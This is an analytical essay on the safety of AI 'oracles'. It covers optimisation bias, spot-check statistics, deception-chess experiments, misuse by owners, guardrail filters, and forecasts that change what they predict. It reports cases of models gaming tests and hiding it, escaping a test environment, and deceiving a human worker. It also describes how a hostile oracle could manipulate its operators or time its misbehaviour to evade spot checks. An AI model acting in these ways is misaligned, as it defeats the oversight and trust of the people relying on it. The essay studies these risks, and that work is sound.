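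How far this applies to an oracle depends on the question. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished between asking an oracle for predictions and asking it to solve problems. "How many hospital beds will the capital need in March?" is a request for a prediction about something the asker has already specified. When asked to solve a problem, such as "How can we stop the epidemic?", the oracle picks its answer from an enormous range of options.

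Picking the best-looking option makes an oracle's answer less reliable, even if the oracle has no bad intentions. Suppose it estimates how well each of ten equally good plans would work, and each estimate contains a random, normally distributed error. The plan with the highest score is the one with the most favorable error, which averages about 1.5 standard deviations. With a million plans, that error averages nearly 5. A forecast about a single plan that somebody else proposed doesn't have this bias.

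An owner could therefore avoid much of the danger by thinking up the plans and asking only for forecasts, but would never get a plan that people couldn't have thought of. The owner would also have to restrict which forecasts people could request, because an accurate prediction of the text of a paper announcing a cure for cancer in 2040 would contain the cure. In a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky brought up the related idea of saving the world with a system that only predicts text. He objected that people would be trying to get fully general abilities by predicting text about goal-directed reasoning, and that this "doesn't actually help".

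Ngo doubted that hard problems always need the dangerous kind of search. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), written after the discussion, begins by noting that AI has met several grand challenges, including chess, with systems far less general than expected. Yudkowsky agreed that machines can beat people at many tasks without being able to take over the world, but he had much bigger tasks in mind. In Rohin Shah's (2022) summary of his position, either AI destroys the world or somebody first uses it for an act drastic enough to stop careless developers, and in both cases the AI is producing plans that transform the world. For a smaller task, such as designing better batteries, an oracle may never need a search that strong.

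### Plans that people can't judge

Yudkowsky gave two examples in 2012 of answers that people would have to take on faith. In the first, Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, tells you to move your pawn or lose the game. If you ask why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. In the second, an oracle gives a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, and nobody can independently work out whether the protein will even fold as the oracle predicts.

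After a dozen such answers, an owner might instruct the oracle to give only plans that people can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this creates a new problem, because somebody has to define a good explanation. If the oracle scores answers by their outcomes, a false explanation can score higher than a true one whenever believing it leads people to the result the oracle counts as good. If it scores them by whether the user ends up with accurate beliefs, it may favour answers that make themselves true. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle answers that death is unavoidable, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

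Karnofsky replied in the comments under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* by proposing a procedure. He supposed that someone had found an efficient approximation to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. As in his original sketch, the program would only display the best policy. Fixed routines with no goal of their own would make the policy readable and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, carry out the policy by means other than the program, and automate more of the work only after repeated good results.

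Yudkowsky answered that nobody knows what AIXI's calculations refer to. AIXI predicts its inputs by running a huge range of programs, some of which may represent the world as atoms and others as something stranger. Its users could tell it to maximise a signal from its sensors, but not to cure a patient. He also doubted that a fixed routine could explain an alien plan without reasoning about which statements people would understand or misunderstand, and a system that reasons this way is already choosing its words for their effect on the reader.

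Explaining a plan looks easier than it did in 2012, because language models can describe plans in fluent English even though nobody wrote a routine for this. But the explanation may not match the calculation that produced the plan, and a reader who can't follow the plan can't tell whether it does.

### Which answers can people check?

People don't need to understand how an oracle found an answer if they can check the answer itself. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics with proofs that a computer can check line by line. The result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

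Yudkowsky made an exception for answers of this kind. He told Ngo that if printing a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would switch to that research at once. He thought science was more dangerous, partly because people have to read and judge the results. A system that does science must also form hypotheses about the real world and may have to devise experiments, which means searching for setups with particular consequences.

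A new drug is harder to check than a proof. A laboratory can make Yudkowsky's cancer protein and see how it folds, and a trial can show whether patients get better. But if nobody in a trial of 3,000 people has a particular side effect, the trial shows with 95% confidence only that it affects fewer than about 1 person in 1,000. A two-year trial also can't detect harm that takes ten years to appear. Regulators accept these gaps because nobody designs ordinary drugs to cause harm that trials miss, but a hostile oracle could design one that does.

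Institutional and economic reforms are even harder to test. A government can't give a new constitution to a random half of its citizens and compare the two groups. The effects may take decades to appear, by which time much else will have changed, and the reform may be impossible to reverse. Pilot schemes help with small changes, although a policy that works in one town may work only because other towns haven't adopted it. People mostly have to judge a large reform by whether the reasoning behind it sounds right, and a persuasive oracle could make bad reasoning sound right.

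Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how useful a limited system could be. Ngo suggested having it research how to make AI safe. Yudkowsky thought this was nothing like proving theorems, and said he knew of no act big enough to protect the world that needed only mathematics, or only analyzing data the system had not helped collect.

### How much do spot checks prove?

An owner who can't check every answer could check a random sample. If a share p of the answers is bad, and a checker always recognises a bad one, the chance that 1,000 random checks find nothing is $(1-p)^{1000}$. That chance falls to 5% when

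$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.003.$$

After a thousand checks that find no errors, the owner can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. That might be good enough for a school tutor, but if the oracle has given a million answers, an error rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 bad ones.

The checks are even less effective against a single planted answer. If only one of the million answers is bad, a random sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the owner would have to check 950,000 answers.

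These figures hold only if checkers recognise every bad answer they see. If they recognise only a tenth, a thousand clean checks are consistent with an error rate of about 3%, or 30,000 bad answers in a million. If they never recognise some kind of harm, a clean record of any length is no evidence that the answers are free of it.

If the owner picks a random sample to check after the oracle has answered a batch of questions, even a hostile oracle can't behave well on only the answers that will be checked. But the result applies only to that batch, and a system with goals of its own could wait for a more important one before misbehaving. If the owner can tell which answers could do great harm, it makes more sense to check all of those and sample the rest.

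In a similar exchange, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether training could get a system to spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system is lethal if it designs tiny machines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. The average over a system's work is a poor measure of safety when one success is enough to do the damage.

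### Practising on chess advisers

Chess lets people practise taking advice from something much cleverer that may be deceiving them, because machines already play it far better than people. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes training two kinds of chess oracle. One would be trained to help the player win, and the other to make the player lose by giving bad advice that looks good enough to follow. The player knows the odds of getting each kind but not which one is giving the advice.

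At first, all the participants would be AI systems that learn by playing millions of games, and people could later replace the AI player. The player would choose a move before hearing any advice and could then switch only to a move the oracle proposed, which would show whether the advice made a difference. Miller and colleagues wanted to know how likely an oracle must be to be friendly before its advice is worth hearing. It would be worse news if players learned to ignore any oracle with less than a 40% chance of being friendly than if the threshold were 20%. They also wanted to vary the length of the messages and test whether being able to ask questions helps.

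They expected this to be difficult even for a friendly oracle. The best move can look bizarre to a human, and a hostile oracle can say anything a friendly one can. So the friendly oracle may have to find moves that not only are strong but also look strong.

People have since tried a version with human advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which a fairly weak player, advised by three stronger players, faced a computer program. Zane was the honest adviser, and the other two secretly wanted the player to lose. The player won, but at the end he was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had made up a warning that a queen move Zane supported would get the queen trapped. The player avoided the move, and computer analysis later showed that the queen really could have been trapped. He also rejected a sacrifice that Zane believed would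 win, because it looked suspicious.

The player said he had concentrated on judging moves rather than advisers, and that it was much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. This is mildly encouraging, because it means advice can help even someone who trusts the wrong adviser. But the advisers weren't much better players than he was, and the liar he trusted had planned to be almost entirely honest until late in the game. The liar never got the chance to betray him because the computer played so badly.

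In a second game the gap in skill was wider, and the player lost. He was new to chess and his advisers were experienced. They could discuss little with him beyond the next move or two, so they argued from general principles. This made it harder for the honest adviser to show why his suggestions were better. With time running out, the player made a capture that a liar recommended and the honest adviser called a terrible blunder. Deception wasn't his only problem, because he was also confused about chess notation.

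Zane organised only two games, far too few to measure anything, but they show that "Is this good advice?" and "Is this adviser honest?" can have different answers. A chess player can often tell within a few moves whether the advice was good, but the owner of an oracle that has recommended an economic reform may have to wait decades to find out.

### Does it matter who carries out the plan?

Yudkowsky expects people to follow plans they can't judge, and sometimes this is rational. Miller and colleagues describe a game with a prize behind one of N doors, where the player may open only one. An adviser who may or may not be friendly knows which door has the prize. A random guess has a 1/N chance of winning, so the player should follow the advice whenever the chance that the adviser is friendly is above 1/N. With 100 doors, a 2% chance is enough. A dying patient or the leader of an army that is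 losing a war may be in a similar position.

The players in this game can lose only the prize. If a good plan would gain G and a bad one would lose L, compared with doing nothing, the advice is worth following only when the chance that the plan is good exceeds L/(G + L). When the possible loss is 99 times the possible gain, that chance must be more than 99%. A careful owner would turn down many plans by this rule, but an owner who has seen hundreds of answers work may feel 99% confident without good reason. Tighter containment doesn't solve this, because the owner chooses to let the harmful plan out.

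Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed a planner that writes down its plans for people to look at instead of carrying them out. Yudkowsky asked where the extra safety would come from. If a superintelligence designs tiny machines, he said, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person reads them and retypes them into an email.

He is right about the email, because the person retyping it can't see what the sequence will do. But people can reject a plan with an obvious fault, so the protection they give depends on the question. Yudkowsky admitted in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that he hadn't got far in working out precisely how much a person's approval of an AI's suggestion adds.

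Ngo then suggested a planner that deals only with hypothetical situations. Given a description of a situation it isn't in, it outputs a plan that would work there. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous. But he thought that training might not produce a system that cares only about hypotheticals, and that a plan that would kill the system's operators in an imagined situation might also kill them in the real one. Anyone could also feed it a description of the real world. Soares noted that it would still only be describing plans, and Yudkowsky replied that it was one line of code away from carrying them out.

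Ngo's last suggestion was to train the system to give only short plans in broad outline. Yudkowsky answered that he could easily write a safe program that did this by printing "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He worried instead about how hard a system has to think to come up with a useful plan. A short plan leaves less room for hidden flaws, but people then have to work out the details, which they can't do for a technology they don't understand.

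### Does solving hard problems produce goals?

So far the argument doesn't require the oracle to want anything, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it probably would. In *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they start with a thermostat, which keeps a room at a steady temperature. That looks a little like wanting, but a thermostat doesn't predict consequences or search for actions that lead to the ones it prefers. Another part of the supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, discusses persistence. Humanity solves big problems in science and engineering through people and institutions that don't give up, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a mind without that persistence could achieve as much.

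The goals may differ from the ones the developers trained for. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, compares training with evolution. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but people came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and later invented birth control.

Ngo thought the comparison with humans exaggerated the danger. Humans evolved in a harsh world and in societies that rewarded seeking power, whereas a system that trains on scientific problems gets much less practice at it. He pointed to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which could do some reasoning but had little agency and became incoherent over longer tasks. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 relied on memorising huge numbers of shallow patterns, and that deeper abilities carry over from one task to another, just as a system that learns to drive red cars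 will be able to drive blue ones. Evolution never selected humans for building nuclear power stations, but it did select them for making flint handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the brains that could do those things could later build power stations.

Since then, abilities have indeed tended to arrive together, and the leading models of 2026 are good at mathematics, engineering and programming. But being able to do something doesn't mean having the goal of doing it. A commenter on Soares's post observed that they could come up with plans for destroying the world without wanting to carry them out.

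Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from real systems in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, also in the supplement. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem, and sometimes altered the tests. Users said it hid the cheating in other files. OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment to get a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

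In each case the model was working on an assigned task and used a method that the people who set the task hadn't wanted. This is good evidence that a search can find unwelcome routes to a goal, but weaker evidence that the models had lasting goals of their own. All three models could also do more than answer questions. An oracle that gives one answer and keeps no memory has less to gain from persistence, although training it on problems that take months to solve might still reward persistence.

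An owner's ability to check a plan that nobody understands depends heavily on whether the oracle has goals. If the oracle is honest and has no goals, as LawZero hopes its Predictor will be, the owner can ask what the plan would do to the food supply, or how many people it would kill within 30 years. The plan may still have a side effect that nobody thinks to ask about. But if the oracle has the goal of getting people to adopt the plan, it has a reason to lie in answer to all of these questions, and the owner has to rely on checks that don't involve the oracle.

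## The view that the danger lies with owners and users

Some writers think that if LawZero succeeds and somebody builds an honest oracle with no goals, it would still be very dangerous because of what people would do with its answers. One commenter under *Dreams of Friendliness* pointed out that even a friendly oracle could do great damage if someone asked it how to take over the world and the answer worked.

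### The first owner

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom expected that the first group to own an oracle would gain immense power. They also argued that an oracle is as powerful when its creators direct it as it would be if it acted on its own.

Much of the writing on oracles is about whether a hostile one could take over the world using only the answers it gives from inside its box. Anyone who thinks it could should also worry about a hostile owner with an obedient oracle. The owner has money, employees and legal authority, and doesn't have to get past a gatekeeper. But the owner has to think of the right questions and find people to carry out the answers, which takes time and gives others a chance to notice.

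The 2012 paper adds that the size of the prize favours people who cut corners. Precautions take time, so a group that skips them tends to finish before others of similar ability. The first owner is therefore likely to be less careful than the average group that tried, even if most groups were careful.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that an oracle that works as intended could still give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, which the operator might not use for the common good. He thought that using an oracle could also be extremely dangerous for the operator, since it offers only limited protection against foolish use. A well-meaning health ministry, for example, could forget to ask about side effects. In 2008, Yudkowsky was similarly uneasy about people using powers that no human could have invented. He noted that politicians can already launch nuclear weapons that they couldn't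 have invented.

Limiting access to a few trusted people makes everyone else depend on them. Bostrom argued that even if an oracle accepted questions only from a designated authority, that authority could become corrupt or be blackmailed.

When Wilson raised the problem of misuse in 2005, Bostrom answered that it wasn't unique to oracles. He argued that some group, whether the Pentagon or the United Nations, will control the first superintelligence, and asked which design would be best in that group's hands. An unwise owner might ask an oracle dangerous questions, but without an oracle the same owner would presumably build an unsafe world-transforming AI directly.

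By 2014 Bostrom had described a partial exception. A sovereign, an AI that acts on its own over the long term, could in principle give no person or group special influence and resist any attempt to change its aims. An oracle can't do that, because it does nothing until someone asks it a question. Bostrom concluded that it isn't easy to say which is safer. An oracle is easier to confine, while a sovereign offers some protection against a corrupt or unwise operator. But someone has to choose the sovereign's aims, and a selfish builder could choose selfish ones. A sovereign that resists all changes to its aims will also resist attempts to correct the builder's mistakes.

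### Four premises

The case against possessing an honest oracle depends on four premises:

1. Some true answers are harmful, and people can use them to do harm.
2. Owners or users will ask for those answers.
3. Nothing in the system will stop them.
4. Rivalry weakens the checks outside the system, such as laws, auditors and cautious colleagues.

If the first three claims are true, somebody will get a harmful answer unless an outside check prevents it. The fourth is a reason to expect outside checks to fail. Someone who accepts the first three but rejects the fourth could still think that a well-regulated oracle would be safe to own.

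The first premise holds better for some kinds of answers than for others. A recipe for a toxin is of little use to someone without a laboratory, whereas anyone with a computer may be able to exploit a flaw in a bank's software. The same answer may also help defenders, so it matters who can act on it first.

The second premise is easy to believe if the oracle has many users. If one person in a million would ask for help with mass murder, and the oracle has a million users, the chance that at least one of them would ask is

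$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 0.63.$$

With only a dozen users, the chance falls to about 1 in 80,000 if they are typical people, but people who obtain that kind of position may not be. In the comments under *Superintelligence 15*, the science and religion writer Clay Farris Naff imagined an aggressive narcissist in charge of an oracle, and gave Henry VIII and Stalin as examples of what to expect. He thought that such men are far from rare and that institutions usually restrain them. Owners who aren't tyrants could also ask for something terrible. For example, an official who sincerely believes that a rival country is about to attack might ask how to cripple it first.

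*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that any real system has limited resources, so its makers will have chosen which users it serves. The paper also notes that building one oracle would be evidence that others are possible. This supports the fourth premise, because the first owner would have reason to expect competitors. An owner who expects a rival oracle within months may see an outside review mainly as a delay, although models of such races differ on how much safety the competitors would give up.

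### Why a system without goals can't refuse

The third premise is about the oracle itself. Armstrong argued for oracles on the grounds that even Hitler and Gandhi could agree on what an oracle should do. This neutrality makes an oracle easy to specify, but it also means that nothing in the specification would make the oracle refuse anyone.

Better training can't fix this while keeping the system free of goals. If a system refuses to help a poisoner because it would rather the victim lived, it has a goal, since having a goal means preferring one outcome to another. So a system with no goals can't refuse of its own accord. It may predict accurately that its answer will lead to a murder, but it has no preference about whether the murder happens.

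A soldier may refuse to fire, or a clerk may leak a plan, and governments have usually needed many such people to cooperate in large crimes. One person's judgment can also matter. *Superintelligence* recalls that in September 1983 a faulty Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile strike. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged it a false alarm, and some people credit his decision with preventing a nuclear war. An owner who gets plans and weapon designs from an oracle needs fewer scientists and advisers, and so has fewer people to persuade.

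A well-meaning AI agent might take over some of this role. Naff thought the risk of human abuse was a reason to prefer an AI with enough autonomy to refuse a genocidal command over a "safe-seeming oracle". Anthropic is trying to build something like this. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train Claude, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude can act as a "conscientious objector" to instructions from the company. They count an illegitimate seizure of power by a group of people using AI, including Anthropic itself, among the worst catastrophes. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes the constitution's instruction that Claude refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The article observes that people usually reserve conscientious objection for those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers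 and doctors.

Such a refusal is still a weak check on a determined owner. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is imperfect and that Claude's behaviour may not match the document. They also note that Claude often lacks context, can't always verify what people tell it, and may be deliberately deceived. An owner could lie about a project's purpose or divide it into harmless-looking parts. If the model still refuses, the owner can retrain it, and Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude not to resist legitimate retraining. They say that thieves, and employees who bypass the company's official processes, have no legitimate authority over the model. Refusal may therefore restrain those people more than it restrains the company acting through its official processes.

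An agent that can refuse also has to care about outcomes, and it could care about the wrong ones, which raises the dangers that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Removing an oracle's goals would protect people from those dangers, but it would also remove any good intentions that might have protected them from its owner.

### Adding a filter

Supporters of oracles can reply that a system with a filter doesn't need a conscience. Bostrom suggested building an oracle that refuses to answer whenever it predicts that answering would lead to a catastrophe, under some rough definition of the term. LawZero's guardrail develops the same idea further. An earlier version, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, starts from a written safety rule. The system considers the plausible ways to interpret the rule, estimates the chance that an output would break at least one of them, and rejects the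 output if that chance is too high.

A filter like this can make the third premise false for ordinary users. They can't change the code, and if the Predictor is honest, it will give the filter an honest estimate of the harm. The filter is a real obstacle, though users may still find ways around it.

The owner's position is different, because the filter enforces whatever rule it is given. Suppose a government owns the oracle and asks for a plan to bring down its neighbour's government, and LawZero's scaffold withholds any answer for which Δ, its measure of the rise in the odds of the harm H, reaches 1. If H means "more than 1,000 deaths", the Predictor might estimate its chance at 2% with the answer and 1% without, so Δ is about 0.7 and the scaffold releases the plan. If H means "the illegal overthrow of a government", the chances might be 60% and 5%, so Δ is about 3.35 and the scaffold withholds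 the plan. The Predictor's estimates are honest in both cases, but the result depends on who defines H.

The formula is also more lenient towards people who are already likely to do harm. An answer that raises the chance of a war from 1% to 5% gives a Δ of about 1.65, but raising it from 90% to 95% gives only about 0.75. With the same threshold of 1, the scaffold would withhold the answer from a peaceful government and give it to one that was about to invade. This makes some sense as a measure of what the answer adds, but most people wouldn't want to treat an aggressor this way.

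*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes to allow or block actions "based on our risk tolerances". When a company owns the system, "our" may in practice mean the company's. The company can raise the threshold, narrow the definition of harm or run the Predictor without the scaffold, so a filter it controls doesn't restrain it.

Putting the rule inside an agent's values doesn't avoid this, since somebody has to choose the values. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that a constitution normally limits the ruler's power to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's constitution doesn't set out to do this. Askell and Carlsmith note that some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so the company decides both what it says and which models it applies to.

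Values do have one advantage over a separate filter because they are part of the trained model. A thief can copy an oracle without its filter, but would have to retrain or trick a stolen agent to get around its values.

An owner could give up sole control of the filter. For example, a regulator could set the threshold, or several people who don't work for the owner could each hold one of the keys needed to change it. A commenter under *Superintelligence 15* compared this to launching a nuclear weapon, which takes separate people acting together, and asked how anyone would know that all the key-holders were honest. It would help if the owner didn't appoint them and couldn't run another copy of the system elsewhere. The third premise would then be false for the owner too, but only while those people stayed independent.

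### Which facts would decide each premise

Researchers can test the first premise by giving similar groups the same harmful task, with and without the system, and measuring how much the system helps. They would also need to know whether defenders with the same answers could act in time. If the system helps attackers only a little, or defenders can reliably act in time, the premise fails for that kind of harm.

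Records of what people ask would help with the second. Developers can count harmful requests from the public, but questions from owners and their staff matter at least as much, and outsiders would need access to those logs. The behaviour of people who have held comparable powers in secret, such as the heads of intelligence agencies, is also relevant. Restraint would be more reassuring in people who could have abused their power undetected.

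The third premise depends on facts about a particular system and the organisation that runs it. An inspector could find out who can change the definition of harm, whether the model runs without its filter, and how well the owner protects the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. If the owner's chief executive can get an unfiltered answer without anyone else's agreement, the premise is true of that system, however well the filter works on the public.

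The fourth premise depends on what owners do when a competitor pulls ahead. If they keep expensive safeguards and let outsiders verify them even when this means losing the lead, rivalry is weaker than the argument requires. If they drop the safeguards, or keep them only while they are winning, the premise holds. The premise also depends on how soon a second oracle would follow the first, because an owner who is several years ahead can take time for a long review more easily than one who is a few weeks ahead.

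## Whether a prediction changes what it predicts

Some forecasts turn out false because people act on them, as the forecast of a bed shortage did in the epidemic example. Others come true for the same reason. If an oracle forecasts that a share price will rise, investors may buy the share and push up the price.

Training can reinforce this side effect. People usually train a forecaster by rewarding it when its forecasts match what happens. If those forecasts can affect the outcome, the system may improve by making the world easier to forecast as well as by learning more about it. The system doesn't need to want this or know that it is happening, because training keeps whatever ways of forecasting have scored well.

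### A bank that fails when people expect it to

Suppose an oracle announces the probability p that a bank will fail this year. Depositors read the announcement, and the more it worries them, the more money they withdraw. The true probability of failure is

$$q = 0.1 + 0.8p.$$

If the oracle announces 0, the bank still has a 10% chance of failing. If it announces 1, the chance is 90%.

The oracle's training uses the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and a lower score is better. The expected loss is

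$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = 0.1 + 0.6p - 0.6p^2.$$

A forecast p is calibrated when it equals the true probability q. Here that happens only at p = 0.5, where the expected loss is 0.25, the highest of any possible announcement. Announcing 0 or 1 gives an expected loss of only 0.1.

To see why, split the loss into two parts:

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second how uncertain the event is. At p = 0.5 the forecast is exactly right, so the first part is 0, but the bank is as likely to fail as not, so the second is 0.25. At p = 0 the forecast is wrong by ten percentage points, which makes the first part 0.01, but the bank has become much more predictable, so the second is only 0.09.

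Announcing 0 and announcing 1 get the same score, so the score doesn't distinguish between saving the bank and ruining it. If training starts slightly below 0.5 and improves the score in small steps, it ends at 0. If it starts slightly above, it ends at 1, and the bank will probably fail. A company that released several versions of the oracle in different countries and kept the one with the best record would also end up with one that makes extreme predictions. Anyone who checked its record would find that it was right nine times out of ten.

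The result depends on how strongly the announcement affects the bank. With a general strength s in place of 0.8, and the calibrated answer still at 0.5, the expected loss is

$$0.25 + (1-2s)(p-0.5)^2.$$

The honest answer scores best when s is below 0.5 and worst when s is above 0.5. But it scores best under weak influence only because this bank is symmetrical. If q = 0.24 + 0.2p, for example, the honest, calibrated answer is 30%, but announcing about 23% scores best and makes the true chance about 29%.

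### Would a different score help?

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster can expect its best score only by reporting exactly what it believes. This guarantee assumes that the report doesn't affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens without this assumption. It defines a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out. Such a forecast is a fixed point.

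They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast in which some other forecast scores better. If the rule is smooth and the way forecasts affect events varies randomly and smoothly, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability. The symmetrical bank with weak influence is one of the exceptions.

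Oesterheld and colleagues also found that, under the Brier score with two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most s times its distance from 0.5. The oracle that announced 23% reaches this limit exactly, at about five percentage points. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen effects, the average error was 0.1, on a scale where two forecasts certain of different outcomes are 1.4 apart.

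Another common rule, the logarithmic score, infinitely penalizes a forecaster for ruling out something that then happens. This stops the oracle from announcing 0 or 1, but it can still steer the outcome. The highest-scoring announcements about the bank become roughly 4% and 96%, with true chances of about 13% and 87% respectively.

With only two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects them, some scoring rules can make the error as small as desired. But these rules have to reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on one might forecast badly where accuracy has little effect on its score. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but its model has only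 two outcomes and includes audits.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong suggested scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody reads. His counterfactual oracle writes down an answer, and a random device then decides whether anyone sees it. If the device hides the answer, an automatic process later scores it by comparing it with what happened. The oracle therefore does best by answering as if nobody will read its answer.

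The formula for the bank doesn't give the chance of failure when no forecast is published, so suppose it is 10%. The oracle's best answer is then 10%. It has no incentive to ruin the bank by frightening depositors, because they never see the answers that are scored. But if the owner publishes the 10% forecast, the true chance of failure rises to 18%, so the forecast is accurate only if it stays unpublished.

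Sometimes people want to know what would happen without a warning. A health ministry needs to know that hospitals will run out of beds if nobody acts, even though the warning will lead it to prevent the shortage. Once the ministry has a plan, though, it also needs to know what will happen after people hear about the plan, and a forecast that assumes no warning doesn't cover that.

The design also has practical drawbacks. If the device hides 1% of the answers, the owner has to ask about 100 questions for each one that contributes to training. Hiding an answer can also affect events. Depositors who are used to a monthly forecast may take a missing one as bad news, and the oracle would then learn to forecast for banks with nervous depositors. The design also assumes that training rewards each answer separately. An oracle whose goal extended to later questions could still use today's answer to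 influence them.

### Allowing only a few answers

Armstrong's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. Its score depends on what happens after they read the answer it picks. If the list is ten company names, for example, the oracle can't output a persuasive argument or a plan with a hidden flaw.

For the bank, the list might be "it will fail" and "it will survive", which depositors treat as failure probabilities of 1 and 0. Either answer turns out to be right 90% of the time, so the oracle still has no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank, and even a one-word answer can ruin it.

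Armstrong accepted that some questions are unsuitable and recommended asking a low-bandwidth oracle only questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing. The question about the bank fails this test. If the oracle says nothing, "it will survive" is clearly the best answer, but once an answer is announced, "it will fail" is just as good. A question about which of ten compounds binds most tightly to a protein passes, since a forecast doesn't affect how they bind. For questions about people, the owner has to know how those people would respond to each answer, which may be as hard as answering the original question.

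A series of short answers can also carry a long message. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 messages, and a user could extract a computer program by asking for one bit at a time. Using several oracles doesn't necessarily help. If one gives the first half of an answer and another gives the second, and the owner can't score either half until both are in, each half might look harmless and still form a dangerous message with the other. Armstrong proposed checking and scoring each part before asking for the next, but this works only for questions that people can divide into parts they can check separately.

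### Forecasting each possible response

Some forecasting questions have no correct answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there are few infections. If it is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and there are many. Every forecast is therefore wrong, which is possible only because the government's response jumps at 50%. When outcomes respond to the forecast without sudden jumps, there is always at least one correct forecast.

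A conditional forecast solves this problem by giving a separate probability for each action the government might take. For example, the forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" remains correct after it is published.

An oracle could forecast that a bank has a 5% chance of failing if depositors withdraw less than a tenth of their money, and a 90% chance if they withdraw more than half. The figures stay accurate after publication as long as the forecast affects the bank only through withdrawals. If other banks read it and stop lending to this one, both figures will be too low.

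The scoring problem remains even when the forecast affects events only through the response people choose. The oracle can influence that choice, and nobody finds out what would have happened under the other responses. For example, if the effects of a government rescue of a bank are hard to predict, an oracle can protect its score by forecasting that the bank will fail without a rescue and that a rescue would be a disaster. The government then lets the bank fail, which confirms the first forecast, and nobody can show that the second was wrong.

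Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to produce correct conditional forecasts, and they proposed two alternatives. The first bases the score on an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true probabilities. The second applies when someone is making a decision, and it ties part of the forecaster's score to how well things turn out for that person. The second method can make honest forecasting the best policy, but it gives the oracle a stake in what happens, which the designers of oracles without goals are trying to avoid.

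### Training that ignores what happens next

LawZero's consequence-invariant training never rewards a system for the effects of its answers. Suppose the oracle currently announces a 40% chance that the bank will fail, which makes the true chance 42%. LawZero's training treats the 42% as a plain fact about the world, so it moves the announcement up towards 42%. Training that rewards the announcement for its effects will move it down, because announcing 30% would have given a loss of 0.226 instead of 0.244.

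If developers repeat the first method, using depositors' reactions to each forecast as data for the next, the announced forecasts rise from 0 to 10%, 18%, 24% and so on towards the calibrated answer of 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that several such training methods lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts under suitable conditions. So in the bank example, consequence-invariant training does remove the incentive to push events either way.

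But an honest announcement of 50% still gives the bank a 50% chance of failing, compared with 10% if the oracle had said nothing. The depositors would be better off with a dishonest oracle that always announced 0. LawZero's guardrail, which withholds answers that make a specified harm much more likely, could deal with this. Raising the chance of failure from 10% to 50% gives a Δ of about 2.2, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the forecast if its designers had listed bank failures as a harm.

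### When several answers would come true

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a bank with three honest forecasts. A newspaper's AI predicts the chance of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true chance after a forecast of p is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so giving any of these forecasts makes it accurate. An honest oracle could give any of them, and which one it gives largely determines whether there is a run.

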